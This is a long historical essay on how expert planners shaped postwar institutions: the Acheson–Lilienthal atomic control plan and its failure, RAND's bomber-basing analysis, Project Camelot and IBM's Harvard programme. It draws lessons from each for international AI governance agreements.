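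Hull and Roosevelt had watched this happen, and from 1942 members of Congress from both parties took part in the State Department's planning. In 1944 Hull went through the draft with eight senators. Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign affairs, were delegates at San Francisco, and White's delegation at Bretton Woods also included two Republican members of Congress. In July 1945 the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 and the Bretton Woods agreements by 61 to 16.

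Consultation explains only part of the difference. The Democrats held a comfortable majority in 1945, although they still needed Republican votes, and Pearl Harbor had discredited the idea that America could stay out of the world's wars. The text was also easier to accept. Because of the veto, the Security Council could not send American troops anywhere against the American government's wishes, which largely removed Lodge's objection. The best argument for involving legislators early may be that they told the planners which terms they would reject while there was still time to change them.

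### American power and the planners' share

A sceptic can explain all of these events without crediting the researchers. On this view, other countries accepted the institutions America wanted because in 1945 it had the strongest economy in the world, the most gold and an undamaged homeland. Bretton Woods is the strongest evidence for this view. Keynes was the more famous economist and arguably had the better plan, but he lost on the size of creditors' obligations because he represented a debtor country.

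Power explains less about why America wanted those particular institutions. America was also the world's main creditor in 1919, yet Wilson failed to get the frontiers he wanted in Paris or to get his treaty through the Senate. In 1943 Roosevelt could have backed a directorate of four powers or a set of regional councils, and America was strong enough to press for either. American strength also did not require White to include a scarce-currency clause, which was aimed at his own country. The planners influenced the choice among the institutions that Washington could impose and Moscow would tolerate.

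The archival record supports a fairly modest claim about the planners' influence. Glant's work on the Inquiry describes careful scholars whose plans failed when the President changed his mind. The December memorandum shows that the same group could supply his wording when he was still undecided. For 1944 and 1945, successive drafts let a reader trace a provision from an official's draft into the Charter or the IMF's articles, but they do not show what Roosevelt would have done with worse advisers. The claim is weakest for the Council on Foreign Relations, because so many of its members held government posts that their influence as officials is hard to separate from the influence of its memoranda.

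Budgets do not predict which effort succeeded. The Inquiry cost the government $240,000 and had little success with the frontiers it proposed, and the War and Peace Studies cost $350,000 and had an uncertain effect. Keynes and White wrote their first drafts as part of their ordinary work, at almost no extra cost, and those drafts became the basis of the IMF. They had a client, since each worked inside the ministry that would conduct his country's negotiations, and they were writing when the old arrangements had collapsed and governments had to agree on something new. They also began more than two years before the conference, which gives some support to Scher and colleagues' wish to have an AI agreement ready before leaders ask for it. Their example is less encouraging for people who would draft such an agreement without a government behind them.

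Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and the effect of having a client is hard to separate from the effect of that client's power, because the most successful planners worked for the most powerful governments. Even a strong client was not enough when another government could refuse, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 when the United States proposed a plan for the international control of atomic energy.

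## Nuclear weapons: the 1946 plan for international control and the RAND Corporation

The plan that the Soviet Union refused began with five consultants, who worked on it for a little over seven weeks and designed an institution that no government ever built. At about the same time, the American air force was setting up a research organisation in California that became the RAND Corporation and studied nuclear weapons for decades. Its analysts wrote mainly about how to fight or prevent a war, and many people credit them with the concepts that later made arms control possible. Wallsten models his proposed institute on RAND for this reason, although several of those concepts came from elsewhere.

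### Five consultants and seven weeks

In January 1946 the United Nations was about to set up an Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government did not yet know what to propose. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the safeguards that America would need. Its members included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project. The committee decided at its first meeting that safeguards made sense only as part of a plan, so on 23 January it appointed a board of five consultants to write one.

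The board's chairman was David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was its main scientific authority. The other three members were senior executives at New Jersey Bell Telephone, the chemical company Monsanto and General Electric. None of the five was a career diplomat or an expert on the Soviet Union.

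They gave the job nearly all their time, toured the secret plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, and could see any information they wanted. At first they disagreed widely and expected only to list some options with their strengths and weaknesses. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a single plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, set out the plan in March. The State Department sold copies for 20 cents and presented the report as a basis for public discussion rather than official policy.

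### Why inspection would not be enough

Most people who had thought about the problem wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons, with inspectors to enforce it. The consultants started with the same idea but gave it up.

The first difficulty with international control was that peaceful and military atomic energy use much the same materials and plants. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium for bombs. If a treaty allows the reactor but forbids the bomb, whether the owner is breaking it depends largely on how he intends to use the plutonium, and inspectors cannot observe his intentions.

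Inspectors would therefore have to watch everything. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that separates uranium by diffusion. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. They would also need to know as much as the people they inspected, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. But few good scientists would want a career of auditing and looking for bad faith, which the consultants thought offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Without such scientists, an agency that only policed would soon fall behind the technology.

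Inspection could also increase the fear it was supposed to reduce. Each country would suspect its rivals of secretly diverting material, and so have a strong reason to divert some itself. Foreign officials who questioned citizens and looked into industrial secrets would also cause resentment, in America as much as anywhere.

The consultants proposed changing what was illegal. If only an international authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine breaks the rules, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. Inspectors no longer have to judge intentions, and the opening of the mine is a "red light" that warns other governments early. Inspection is still necessary but much easier, because finding a prohibited operation is simpler than proving that somebody is misusing a lawful one. Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement similarly forbids unmonitored clusters above a certain size, regardless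 of what their owners compute.

### The Atomic Development Authority

Such a rule was possible because it had to cover only a fairly small set of materials and places. Uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium, the other material of concern, was useful only to someone who already had uranium. Rich deposits of both seemed to be confined to special geological conditions. The consultants expected this to stay true for at least a decade or two.

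Under the 1946 plan, an activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or the right kind of uranium, and turning these into a weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would therefore own the mines, the enrichment plants and the plutonium reactors, and would do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive materials in medicine, running small research reactors, and generating power from "denatured" fuel, which contains an added ingredient that makes it unsuitable for bombs. If atomic power grew large, the Authority would supply about half of it and the other half could be open to competition.

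The Authority would also solve its staffing problem by doing research and running plants. It could offer scientists interesting work, and staff who built reactors would recognise a suspicious one.

The consultants accepted that no UN guard could defend a plant against the country it was in. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would have similar ones on theirs. Even a country that took the denatured fuel from a large power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

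Denaturing was the plan's weakest technical part. Public questions about it led Groves to call together Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety it provided, as the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced in April. In 1962 the American government exploded a device made with the lower-grade plutonium that power reactors produce, so the consultants had probably been too optimistic, at least about plutonium. They had expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and the Authority could have taken over more reactors. But that would have left less for national industries and given governments less reason to join.

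The report had a larger political gap. The consultants separated the steps that had to happen in a fixed order for the plan to work from those whose timing affected only whether governments would accept it, and left the second kind to negotiators. One of these was the date on which America would stop making bombs, and Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the country to stop at the outset. The distinction is logical, but it meant that the best-informed people in the country had not studied what was probably Moscow's main concern. During a transition of several years, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists and hand over its uranium while the United States still had its bombs, factories and experienced staff.

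### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the UN. Baruch kept most of the consultants' design but changed its enforcement. According to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the consultants had said nothing about penalties because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violations and said no country should be able to veto punishment in the Security Council.

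He had a reasonable argument. A treaty may be worth little if its strongest members can break it without punishment, and the Senate might well have rejected such a treaty. The original plan relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and so depended on Soviet goodwill.

But the veto mattered less under the consultants' design than Baruch supposed. If the Soviet Union seized a plant, other governments would learn of it quickly and would have plants of their own. They could build bombs or go to war despite a Soviet veto, and no vote could force them to, even without the veto. Baruch's change therefore added little security, yet he was asking Moscow to give up the veto it had insisted on at Yalta the year before.

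Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention that would ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months, with a system of control to come later. Each government wanted the other to take the main risk first. Only the United States had any bombs, so under Gromyko's plan it would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

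Soviet diplomats made the point about timing for years. According to the UN record of a later General Assembly debate, an opponent of the plan argued that America meant to keep its bombs and remain free to use them. The American side replied that the Soviet proposal had no effective means of enforcement. The Soviet Union also objected to losing the veto, and to an authority with a Western majority that would own mines and factories on Soviet territory. This last objection was to the consultants' central idea, so dropping Baruch's additions would not have removed it.

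Stalin sped up his bomb project after Hiroshima, and he may not have wanted an agreement on any terms he was likely to get. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. In November 1946 Molotov suggested adding an international control body to the Soviet disarmament proposal, but he wanted to create it through the Security Council.

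### The votes at the United Nations

Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 20 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American principles, in its first vote on an atomic plan since June, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946). But Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had shown displeasure at American inflexibility, as Time's *Atomic Age* reported, and Baruch had to accept a Canadian amendment that sent the text back to a working committee. Gromyko refused to take part in the discussion.

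The commission adopted its report on 30 December, including the recommendation against a veto on punishments, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). The vote had no practical effect because the plan needed the Soviet Union's agreement. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution supporting the commission's work. The General Assembly endorsed the plan that November but could not oblige anyone to carry it out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

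Zaidi and Dafoe, who were then working on AI governance, studied these negotiations in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) and called the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, they had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945, and by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. On this account, a better plan from the consultants would probably have failed too. In 1948 Soviet delegates made a partial concession on timing, offering to let the ban and the controls take effect together, but they still rejected international ownership.

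The American government adopted most of the consultants' design as official policy within three months, which few research groups have achieved. Zaidi and Dafoe find that technical experts can shape policy but that opponents may call them politically naive. In this case the criticism had some merit, because the board had no member whose role was to explain what Stalin might accept.

Governments eventually adopted something close to the system the consultants had rejected. They created the IAEA in 1957, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 countries own their reactors and enrichment plants while IAEA inspectors check what they do with the material. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade, so inspection of national plants has apparently worked better than the consultants expected.

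It has also had an easier job than the consultants, who were trying to restrain the two strongest states in the world. Most countries under inspection have either decided that they do not want a bomb or depend on an ally that has one, and the treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep theirs. The consultants were right about one danger, since Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until 1991 while inspectors visited its declared sites.

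### RAND and the Air Force

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the American army's air forces, wanted to keep some of the scientists who had helped to win the war. In 1945 he arranged a $10 million contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company for Project RAND (short for "research and development"), which would do long-term research on air warfare. Its budget was about twenty times the full cost of the Inquiry in 1917–19, not adjusted for inflation. In 1948 RAND, which by then had about 200 staff, left Douglas and became an independent non-profit corporation in Santa Monica, with financial help from the Ford Foundation.

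The Air Force paid for nearly all of RAND's early work but did not choose every question it studied. According to RAND's review of its first fifty years (RAND, 1996), the founders believed that researchers would produce valuable results if they had access to the Air Force at every level and were free to set their own goals. Staff visited factories, supply depots and airfields, and took part in the service's long-range planning. Their reports carried a notice that the conclusions were not official Air Force opinion.

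RAND's analysts had real independence on particular questions, since they could tell generals that their plans were bad. They had less on general questions, because an organisation with one main customer could hardly conclude that the country needed fewer bombers and more diplomacy, even if some of its staff thought so.

RAND first hired mainly engineers, mathematicians and physicists, and soon added economists and other social scientists. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, was a consultant. In 1950 the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if neither does. Most projects were less abstract. In what RAND called systems analysis, an analyst would compare several complete ways of doing a military job,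 including the aircraft, fuel, bases and crews, and work out what each could achieve for the same money.

### Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters, asked RAND several questions about its nuclear bombers, chiefly where to base them. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led the work with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz. They finished the main study in 1953 and published the full version, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), within the government a year later.

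Many of the bombers could not fly from America to the Soviet Union and back without refuelling, so the Air Force planned to move them to overseas bases if war came. The team compared this plan with alternatives using four distances: from a base to its targets, to the best points for bombers to enter Soviet defences, to the base's own supplies, and to the places from which Soviet forces could attack it. A base near the Soviet Union is closer to the targets and entry points but easier to attack. Earlier planners had mostly considered these distances separately, but the team calculated their combined effect on fuel, supply costs, bombers lost to Soviet fighters and bombers lost on the ground.

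The case for overseas bases had looked strong, but the team found that the bases were very exposed to a Soviet first strike. A working paper, *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952), raised the possibility that a force overseas could make more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force could from America. At a ratio of two and a half, 100 bombers overseas fly 250 missions in the time that 100 at home fly 100. If the Soviet Union attacks first and destroys 60 of the overseas bombers on the ground, while the ones at home survive, the remaining 40 fly 100 missions and the advantage disappears. If the attack destroys more than 60, it would have been better to keep the bombers at home.

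Flying every mission from America with refuelling in the air would have been safer but would have required a large and expensive fleet of tankers. The team recommended a compromise: station the bombers in America and use overseas bases only for short refuelling stops. An attack on those bases would then be much less likely to catch bombers there than if they were stationed overseas.

The researchers briefed officers throughout the Air Staff and at several commands, and an Air Staff committee reviewed the study in September 1953. The Air Force then accepted the main idea and increasingly used its overseas bases for refuelling and staging. It might eventually have brought the bombers home anyway, because it was buying more tankers and the longer-range B-52 was due within two years. The study probably made the change happen sooner and for better reasons.

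It did not solve the whole problem. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) found that a well-planned surprise attack could also prevent a sizable counterattack from bases in America. Buying more bombers would not help much. If one bomb can destroy an airfield, 20 bombs can destroy all the bombers on 20 airfields, whether there are 1,000 or 2,000. A smaller force with shelters, good warning and spare airfields could be a better deterrent.

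RAND recommended some fifty measures, at a cost of about 5 per cent of planned spending on the strategic bombers and their defence. Its analysts also explained that a large unprotected force was dangerous to its owner because the enemy "could win if and only if he struck first", and so would have a strong reason to attack in a crisis. They added that both sides could protect their forces, and considered this the most important source of stability. By 1960 the Air Force kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes.

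The analysts understood bombers better than they understood the Soviet government. They asked what a competent enemy could do and often used lower estimates of Soviet strength than American intelligence did, a sensible precaution against exaggeration. They also criticised official war games in which Soviet pilots flew into the strongest American defences. But studying what an enemy could do does not show how likely he is to try it. The report's main evidence on that question was that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor although its planners thought the odds were roughly even. In 1961 the Soviet Union had a handful of missiles that could reach America, far fewer than many Americans had feared.

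### Did RAND's concepts make arms control possible?

Wallsten also argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was built on the vocabulary that RAND and affiliated researchers produced. This could justify a similar institute for AI only if the ideas depended on RAND and the treaties depended on the ideas.

The basic idea of deterrence came before RAND's work on it. Bernard Brodie, then at Yale, wrote in 1945 and 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars rather than win them. He also wrote, in the 1946 book *The Absolute Weapon*, that America had to be sure it could retaliate after an attack, which is most of what strategists later called second-strike capability. Wallsten lists Brodie's 1945 paper as a RAND publication, but Brodie joined RAND only in 1951.

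Thomas Schelling spent most of his career at Yale and Harvard. He published his essay on bargaining, which contains much of his theory of threats and commitments, in 1956, before he spent about a year at RAND in 1958–59. There he drew on RAND's work on vulnerable bombers and wrote about how each side's fear of a surprise attack can increase the other's. Herman Kahn developed his ideas at RAND, but he left to found his own institute four years before his 1965 book on escalation appeared.

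Wohlstetter's study is much better evidence of RAND's value. Brodie had said that forces must survive an attack, but he had not shown that the existing American force might not survive one, or what it would cost to fix the problem. Showing this required classified data, several kinds of expert and a few years of work, so a professor could not easily have done it alone. RAND's contribution was to turn Brodie's principle into calculations that a general could act on, and to bring together people who would otherwise have worked separately.

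The connection with treaties is strongest for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. Such limits make sense only if each side accepts that the other must be able to retaliate. Several RAND analysts, including Rowen, had joined the Defense Department under Robert McNamara in 1961 and brought these ways of thinking with them. In 1967 McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences, and Kosygin replied that defences were moral and offensive weapons were not. The Soviet government later changed its position, perhaps because it had absorbed the argument, but also because missile defence was expensive and America had begun to build its own. The same concept could support either policy, and Wohlstetter himself campaigned for American missile defences in 1969.

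The connection with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker. Ireland began campaigning for the treaty at the UN in 1958. Under its central bargain, most countries would agree not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful atomic energy and a promise of disarmament by the nuclear powers. Diplomats could agree on this without a theory of second strikes. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 probably did more than any concept to produce the first agreements, which set up a direct communications link and partially banned nuclear tests in 1963.

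Without RAND, the main ideas of deterrence would probably still have appeared, because university scholars were already writing them down. The detailed analysis of vulnerability might have come several years later, a delay that could have mattered a great deal in the 1950s. RAND also had an advantage over the Acheson–Lilienthal report, because the Air Force could move its own bombers without Soviet agreement.

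### Vietnam, New York and public accountability

RAND's methods worked less well for studying people than for studying aircraft. Wallsten cites a history by Alex Abella, who argues that RAND's analysts assumed people would behave rationally and predictably, which led to disastrous mistakes in Vietnam. Gradually heavier bombing was supposed to change Hanoi's calculations about the war's toll, but it did not.

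RAND's research in Vietnam also suggests that a close relationship with a client, while it helps researchers get their work used, rewards them for agreeable findings. In 1964 RAND began a project for the Defense Department on the motives and morale of the Viet Cong, the communist forces in the south, based on interviews with prisoners and defectors. The first researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, described a disciplined and committed enemy. Leon Gouré then took over and reported that air attacks were damaging morale, which was welcome news to the Air Force and to officials who wanted to continue the bombing. Colleagues who read the same kind of interviews disagreed. RAND had the right information in its files, but Gouré's optimistic account got far more attention from the client.

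The New York City-RAND Institute, which opened in 1969, applied systems analysis to a city government. Its researchers could not measure well how the location of fire stations affected deaths and damage, so they relied largely on fire engines' travel time or distance. Travel time was a reasonable substitute, but it was easy to mistake for the real goal of reducing deaths and damage. The city used the institute's models when it closed fire companies in the 1970s, including some in poor areas that were having many fires. People still dispute how much the closures contributed to the destruction of parts of the Bronx.

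Voters had little chance to correct any of this. RAND's important military studies were secret, and its staff answered to their managers and the officials who paid them. The basing study affected the safety of the whole country, yet hardly anyone outside the government could read it at the time. The Acheson–Lilienthal report also drew on secret information, but it explained its reasoning publicly, and anyone could buy it for 20 cents and dispute it. The public learned much of the truth about official decisions in Vietnam only in 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history that the analyst Daniel Ellsberg had duplicated from RAND's copy.

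Secrecy is easier to defend in the case of the bomber bases, because a public list of American weaknesses would have helped the Soviet Union plan an attack. A research programme on AI governance would have fewer such secrets. It could publish nearly all of its proposed rules and procedures and withhold details such as how inspectors might detect a hidden data centre.

### What carries over to AI

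In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history. She finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warns of mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is plausible, but her review includes only works that use the nuclear comparison, so it cannot show whether aviation or finance would have offered better lessons.

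The Acheson–Lilienthal plan depended on a scarce material that was hard to do without. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but Hatz reports two important differences that Girish Sastry and colleagues identified. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Also, nothing in the nuclear case resembles the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model without repeating the large training run.

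Safe and dangerous activities are also harder to separate in AI. The consultants could let hospitals keep their radioactive tracers because no quantity of tracers makes a bomb. But a data centre that runs a chatbot for customers can use the same chips as one that trains a dangerous model. An international authority that owned every large data centre would therefore own much of an ordinary industry, whereas in 1946 hardly any commercial atomic industry existed. Private companies lead AI development, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, while governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology.

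RAND's central concept has a different limit when applied to AI. Once a country has enough protected weapons to retaliate after any attack, further weapons add little to its security, which is why 5 per cent of a budget could make so much difference. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being strategically valuable. Two rivals in AI might therefore each keep believing that the next model would give them a decisive advantage. Wallsten adds that Schelling's theory suited two main opponents who could roughly observe each other's forces, while AI involves dozens of governments and thousands of companies whose capabilities are hard to observe.

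The political lessons may carry over better than the technical ones. By Hatz's account, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that a rival will not consider an AI agreement fair if it makes one country's lead permanent. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. This precedent is discouraging for anyone who wants an agreement before AI becomes very dangerous.

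The timing of a plan also matters. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that applies the episode to AI, treats the Soviet test of 1949 as the event that ended the chance of a central atomic authority. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right about American attitudes, that chance had nearly gone in 1946, within months of the consultants' report. The consultants had seven weeks to design the institution, and nobody had used the war years to find out on what terms the Soviet Union might join.

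## Project Camelot and the Harvard Program on Technology and Society

In 1964 the US Army planned to spend up to $6 million on Project Camelot, a study of the causes of revolution, and IBM gave Harvard University $5 million for a ten-year programme on technology and society. These were unusually large sums for American social scientists. Both efforts ended early. The Army had a clear use for Camelot's results, and many people in Chile objected to that use. The Harvard Program had money, staff and time, but nobody was waiting to use its findings.

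### The Army's plan to predict revolutions

The Army assigned Camelot to the Special Operations Research Office (SORO), which American University in Washington ran with Army money. According to *Counterinsurgency on Contract* (Rohde, 2007), a history based on the office's archives, people called Camelot the Manhattan Project of social science. Its planners expected it to take three or four years and 140 person-years of professional work, and to produce at least 40 reports by July 1968. The director was Rex Hopper, a sociologist who had studied Latin American revolutions since the 1930s.

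*Project Camelot and Chile* (Horowitz, 1967) reprints a description of the project that SORO sent to scholars in December 1964. Camelot aimed to find ways of estimating a country's potential for internal war, identify what a government could do to reduce it, and find out whether anyone could build a practical system for collecting the necessary information. The Army wanted to use the results to advise and assist friendly governments.

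The planners borrowed their theory from the political scientist Harry Eckstein, who distinguished the preconditions of a revolution, such as deep divisions between social groups, from its precipitants, such as the formation of a guerrilla band. They meant to proceed in four steps:

1. spend the first year building a model from existing research, with a list of the features of a society that affect conflict;
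2. refine the model by comparing 21 internal wars since 1940, from Argentina's revolution of 1943 to Turkey's coup of 1960;
3. study five countries that seemed close to revolution, for which the shortlist in February 1965 was Bolivia, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Venezuela;
4. test the finished model on a single country.

Camelot was a mission-style programme in nearly every respect, with the Army as its client. Its planners also hoped to learn whether one large, integrated project was more likely to produce useful results than a series of small, loosely related studies.

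### How the project became known in Chile

On 5 April 1965 Hopper offered Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist teaching in Santiago, $2,000 to attend a planning conference that August. He enclosed a description that named the Army as the sponsor. Also in April, Hugo Nutini, a Chilean-born anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, travelled to Chile on other business, and SORO asked him to find out informally whether Chileans might take part. Deitchman (1976), who oversaw counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon, writes in his memoir *The Best-Laid Schemes* that Nutini spoke to about 150 people, including government officials. Nutini told Chilean scholars that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, was paying.

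Galtung had already refused Hopper's invitation, and he told his Chilean colleagues why. *A Year After Camelot* (Diuguid, 1966), a report from Santiago, describes a lunch on 23 April at which one of them, Edmundo Fuenzalida, confronted Nutini. The academics then argued among themselves for more than a month before telling a government minister. One of the academics gave the full plan to the editor of the Communist newspaper *El Siglo*, which broke the story on 12 June. American troops had landed in the Dominican Republic only weeks earlier, so Chileans found it easy to believe that the Pentagon was planning something similar for them. Newspapers on the left and the right attacked the project.

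Chile was not on the shortlist. Deitchman suggests that SORO was interested in it as an example of orderly social change. He had recommended that SORO slow down and add countries only after the research had succeeded in the first ones, but Hopper had already sent his letter to Galtung.

The American ambassador, Ralph Dungan, learned of Camelot from the Chilean press and complained to Washington. Someone, almost certainly in the State Department, then leaked the story to *The Washington Star*, and Senator Eugene McCarthy demanded an inquiry. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, cancelled the project on 8 July, a few hours before a congressional hearing on relations between the State and Defense departments.

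Rohde attributes the cancellation mainly to a struggle between the Defense and State departments. In 1965 Defense had more than $20 million for social research, while State's research bureau had $125,000. Deitchman resented State's complaints because, by his account, the Army had briefed its officials on Camelot at least a dozen times. But the diplomats had good reason to worry. In May they had asked the Army to drop a planned study of French-Canadian separatism, which would have offended Canada, and they had no power to stop the Army's other studies. The outcry in Chile gave them an opportunity they would not otherwise have had.

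### Objections to the sponsor and to the science

Nutini evidently thought Chileans would object to the Army's money, since he lied about it. But Galtung's reasons for refusing suggest that having a civilian agency pay for the same research would not have solved the whole problem. He wrote that the Army's support was not why he refused. He thought the project's designers looked at Latin America from above, like managers, and gave too much attention to American military intervention, and he called the project "an insult against Latin America". He later said he saw nothing wrong in general with Defense Department-funded research. Raúl Urzúa, who directed the sociology school at Santiago's Catholic University, did not want to help a foreign country intervene in politics. He also feared that the high salaries on offer would disrupt Chile's small sociology profession.

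These were mostly objections to Camelot's purpose, which had shaped its questions. In its description, SORO treated internal war as the danger and governments as the ones who needed help. Paraguay, which was on the shortlist, was a dictatorship, and some Paraguayans would have been more interested in how to remove their government. A civilian sponsor with the same three objectives would have caused less alarm but would still have faced Galtung's complaint.

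Camelot's design also had a serious scientific weakness, because all 21 of its historical cases were internal wars. A researcher who finds poor, landless peasants in most of them cannot conclude that landlessness leads to revolt without checking how many peaceful countries also have landless peasants. Camelot therefore needed some peaceful countries like Chile for comparison. The sociologist Robert Nisbet thought Camelot might be the worst scientific project since King Canute dealt with the tides, but that verdict is excessive for a feasibility study that had not collected any data.

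Later work suggests that the goal of prediction was not absurd. In 2010 the political scientist Jack Goldstone and colleagues, whose research the CIA funded, published a model that used only a few variables to distinguish unstable countries from stable ones two years ahead, with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Even so, an army would find such a model hard to use. Suppose 5 out of 150 countries are heading for a crisis, and the model classifies about 80 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag 4 of the 5, but also 29 of the other 145. Camelot also aimed to learn how governments could prevent revolutions, which was harder than predicting them. Researchers would have to observe governments' attempts at prevention, and when no revolution followed, they could rarely tell whether one had been coming.

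Camelot had many defenders among American social scientists. Jessie Bernard and Robert Boguslaw, who worked on it, believed they were looking for non-violent solutions to problems that the Army would otherwise handle with force. The sociologist William Goode considered it the most intellectually significant research project of the previous decade. Alfred de Grazia, who edited *American Behavioral Scientist*, asked why the Army could send men to die in foreign conflicts but could not pay for research that might prevent them.

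De Grazia had a point, since the United States was going to intervene in other countries whether or not it understood them. But his argument assumes that American officials would use the research to avoid violence, and Chileans had no way to make sure of that. Better science would not have reassured them either, because a model that could predict and influence political change would have given the Army's opponents more to fear than one that failed.

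### What happened to other researchers, and to the research

The scandal also harmed researchers unconnected with the Army. Diuguid reports that the head of the University of Chile's journalism school had to cancel an opinion survey because the public would not cooperate. More people refused to answer the few polls that continued, especially among the better educated. In August 1965 a Chilean pollster found that only 16 per cent of respondents had heard of Camelot, but they were the most educated respondents and all of them condemned it. Members of Chile's Chamber of Deputies also denounced an American studying the country's industrialists.

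A programme on AI governance could do similar harm. If the Pentagon paid researchers to design inspections of Chinese data centres, officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect that the inspectors would also look for military targets. They might then refuse to talk to independent researchers working on the same problem.

In August 1965 President Johnson told Secretary of State Dean Rusk to ensure that the government sponsored no foreign research that would harm American foreign relations (*Letter to the Secretary of State on Social Science Research*, Johnson 1965). The State Department set up the Foreign Affairs Research Council, which reviewed studies that involved foreign travel or contact with foreigners. Its staff considered how embarrassing a study might be but not its quality, which few of them were trained to assess. In its first two years the council reviewed 284 studies and rejected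 six. It imposed extra conditions in 40 per cent of cases in the first year, often requiring more secrecy.

Social scientists were angrier about this review than about the Army's money. Goode complained that official approval would make every researcher look like a servant of the government. He was probably right, since approval from a second department is unlikely to reassure a foreign official who distrusts the American government.

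Congress had mixed reactions. The Senate cut $1.1 million from the military budget because of the cancellation, according to UPI's *'Project Camelot' Fizzle Brings Cut in Army Funds*. A House subcommittee under Dante Fascell held four days of hearings. Nisbet recounts that most of its members then concluded that the federal government used the behavioural sciences too little and in too scattered a way. The Harvard Crimson's *Liberating the Social Sciences* (1966) describes a Senate bill to create an independent National Foundation for the Social Sciences, which would have received $15–20 million a year and given scholars an alternative to military money. The bill never became law, but in 1968 Congress explicitly added the social sciences to the National Science Foundation's responsibilities.

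The Army continued much of the research. The day after the cancellation, it told SORO to divide the work on communist insurgency into small studies with limited objectives. Officials told the staff to avoid catchy project names and to describe their work to outsiders in terms that universities and foreign governments would accept. The Pentagon also ordered its research offices to classify any document that implied American involvement in another country's internal conflicts. This made the research less open, although foreign scholars had wanted more openness. SORO faced up to 50 redundancies, several senior researchers resigned, and in 1966 it had to change its name.

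The Army learned from Camelot only that a large project with a memorable name was easy to attack. Nobody found out whether the integrated research would have been better, but the Army still concluded that a comprehensive single project was not feasible.

### IBM's grant to Harvard

Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, and IBM's chairman, Thomas J. Watson Jr., jointly announced the Harvard Program on Technology and Society in 1964. Hertzberg reported in *IBM Gives Harvard $5 Million Grant For Study of Effects of Automation* that the university would spend ten years studying the social impact of technological change and automation. The grant came to $500,000 a year, about a third of Camelot's planned annual budget. Emmanuel Mesthene, a philosopher who had worked at RAND, became the programme's director.

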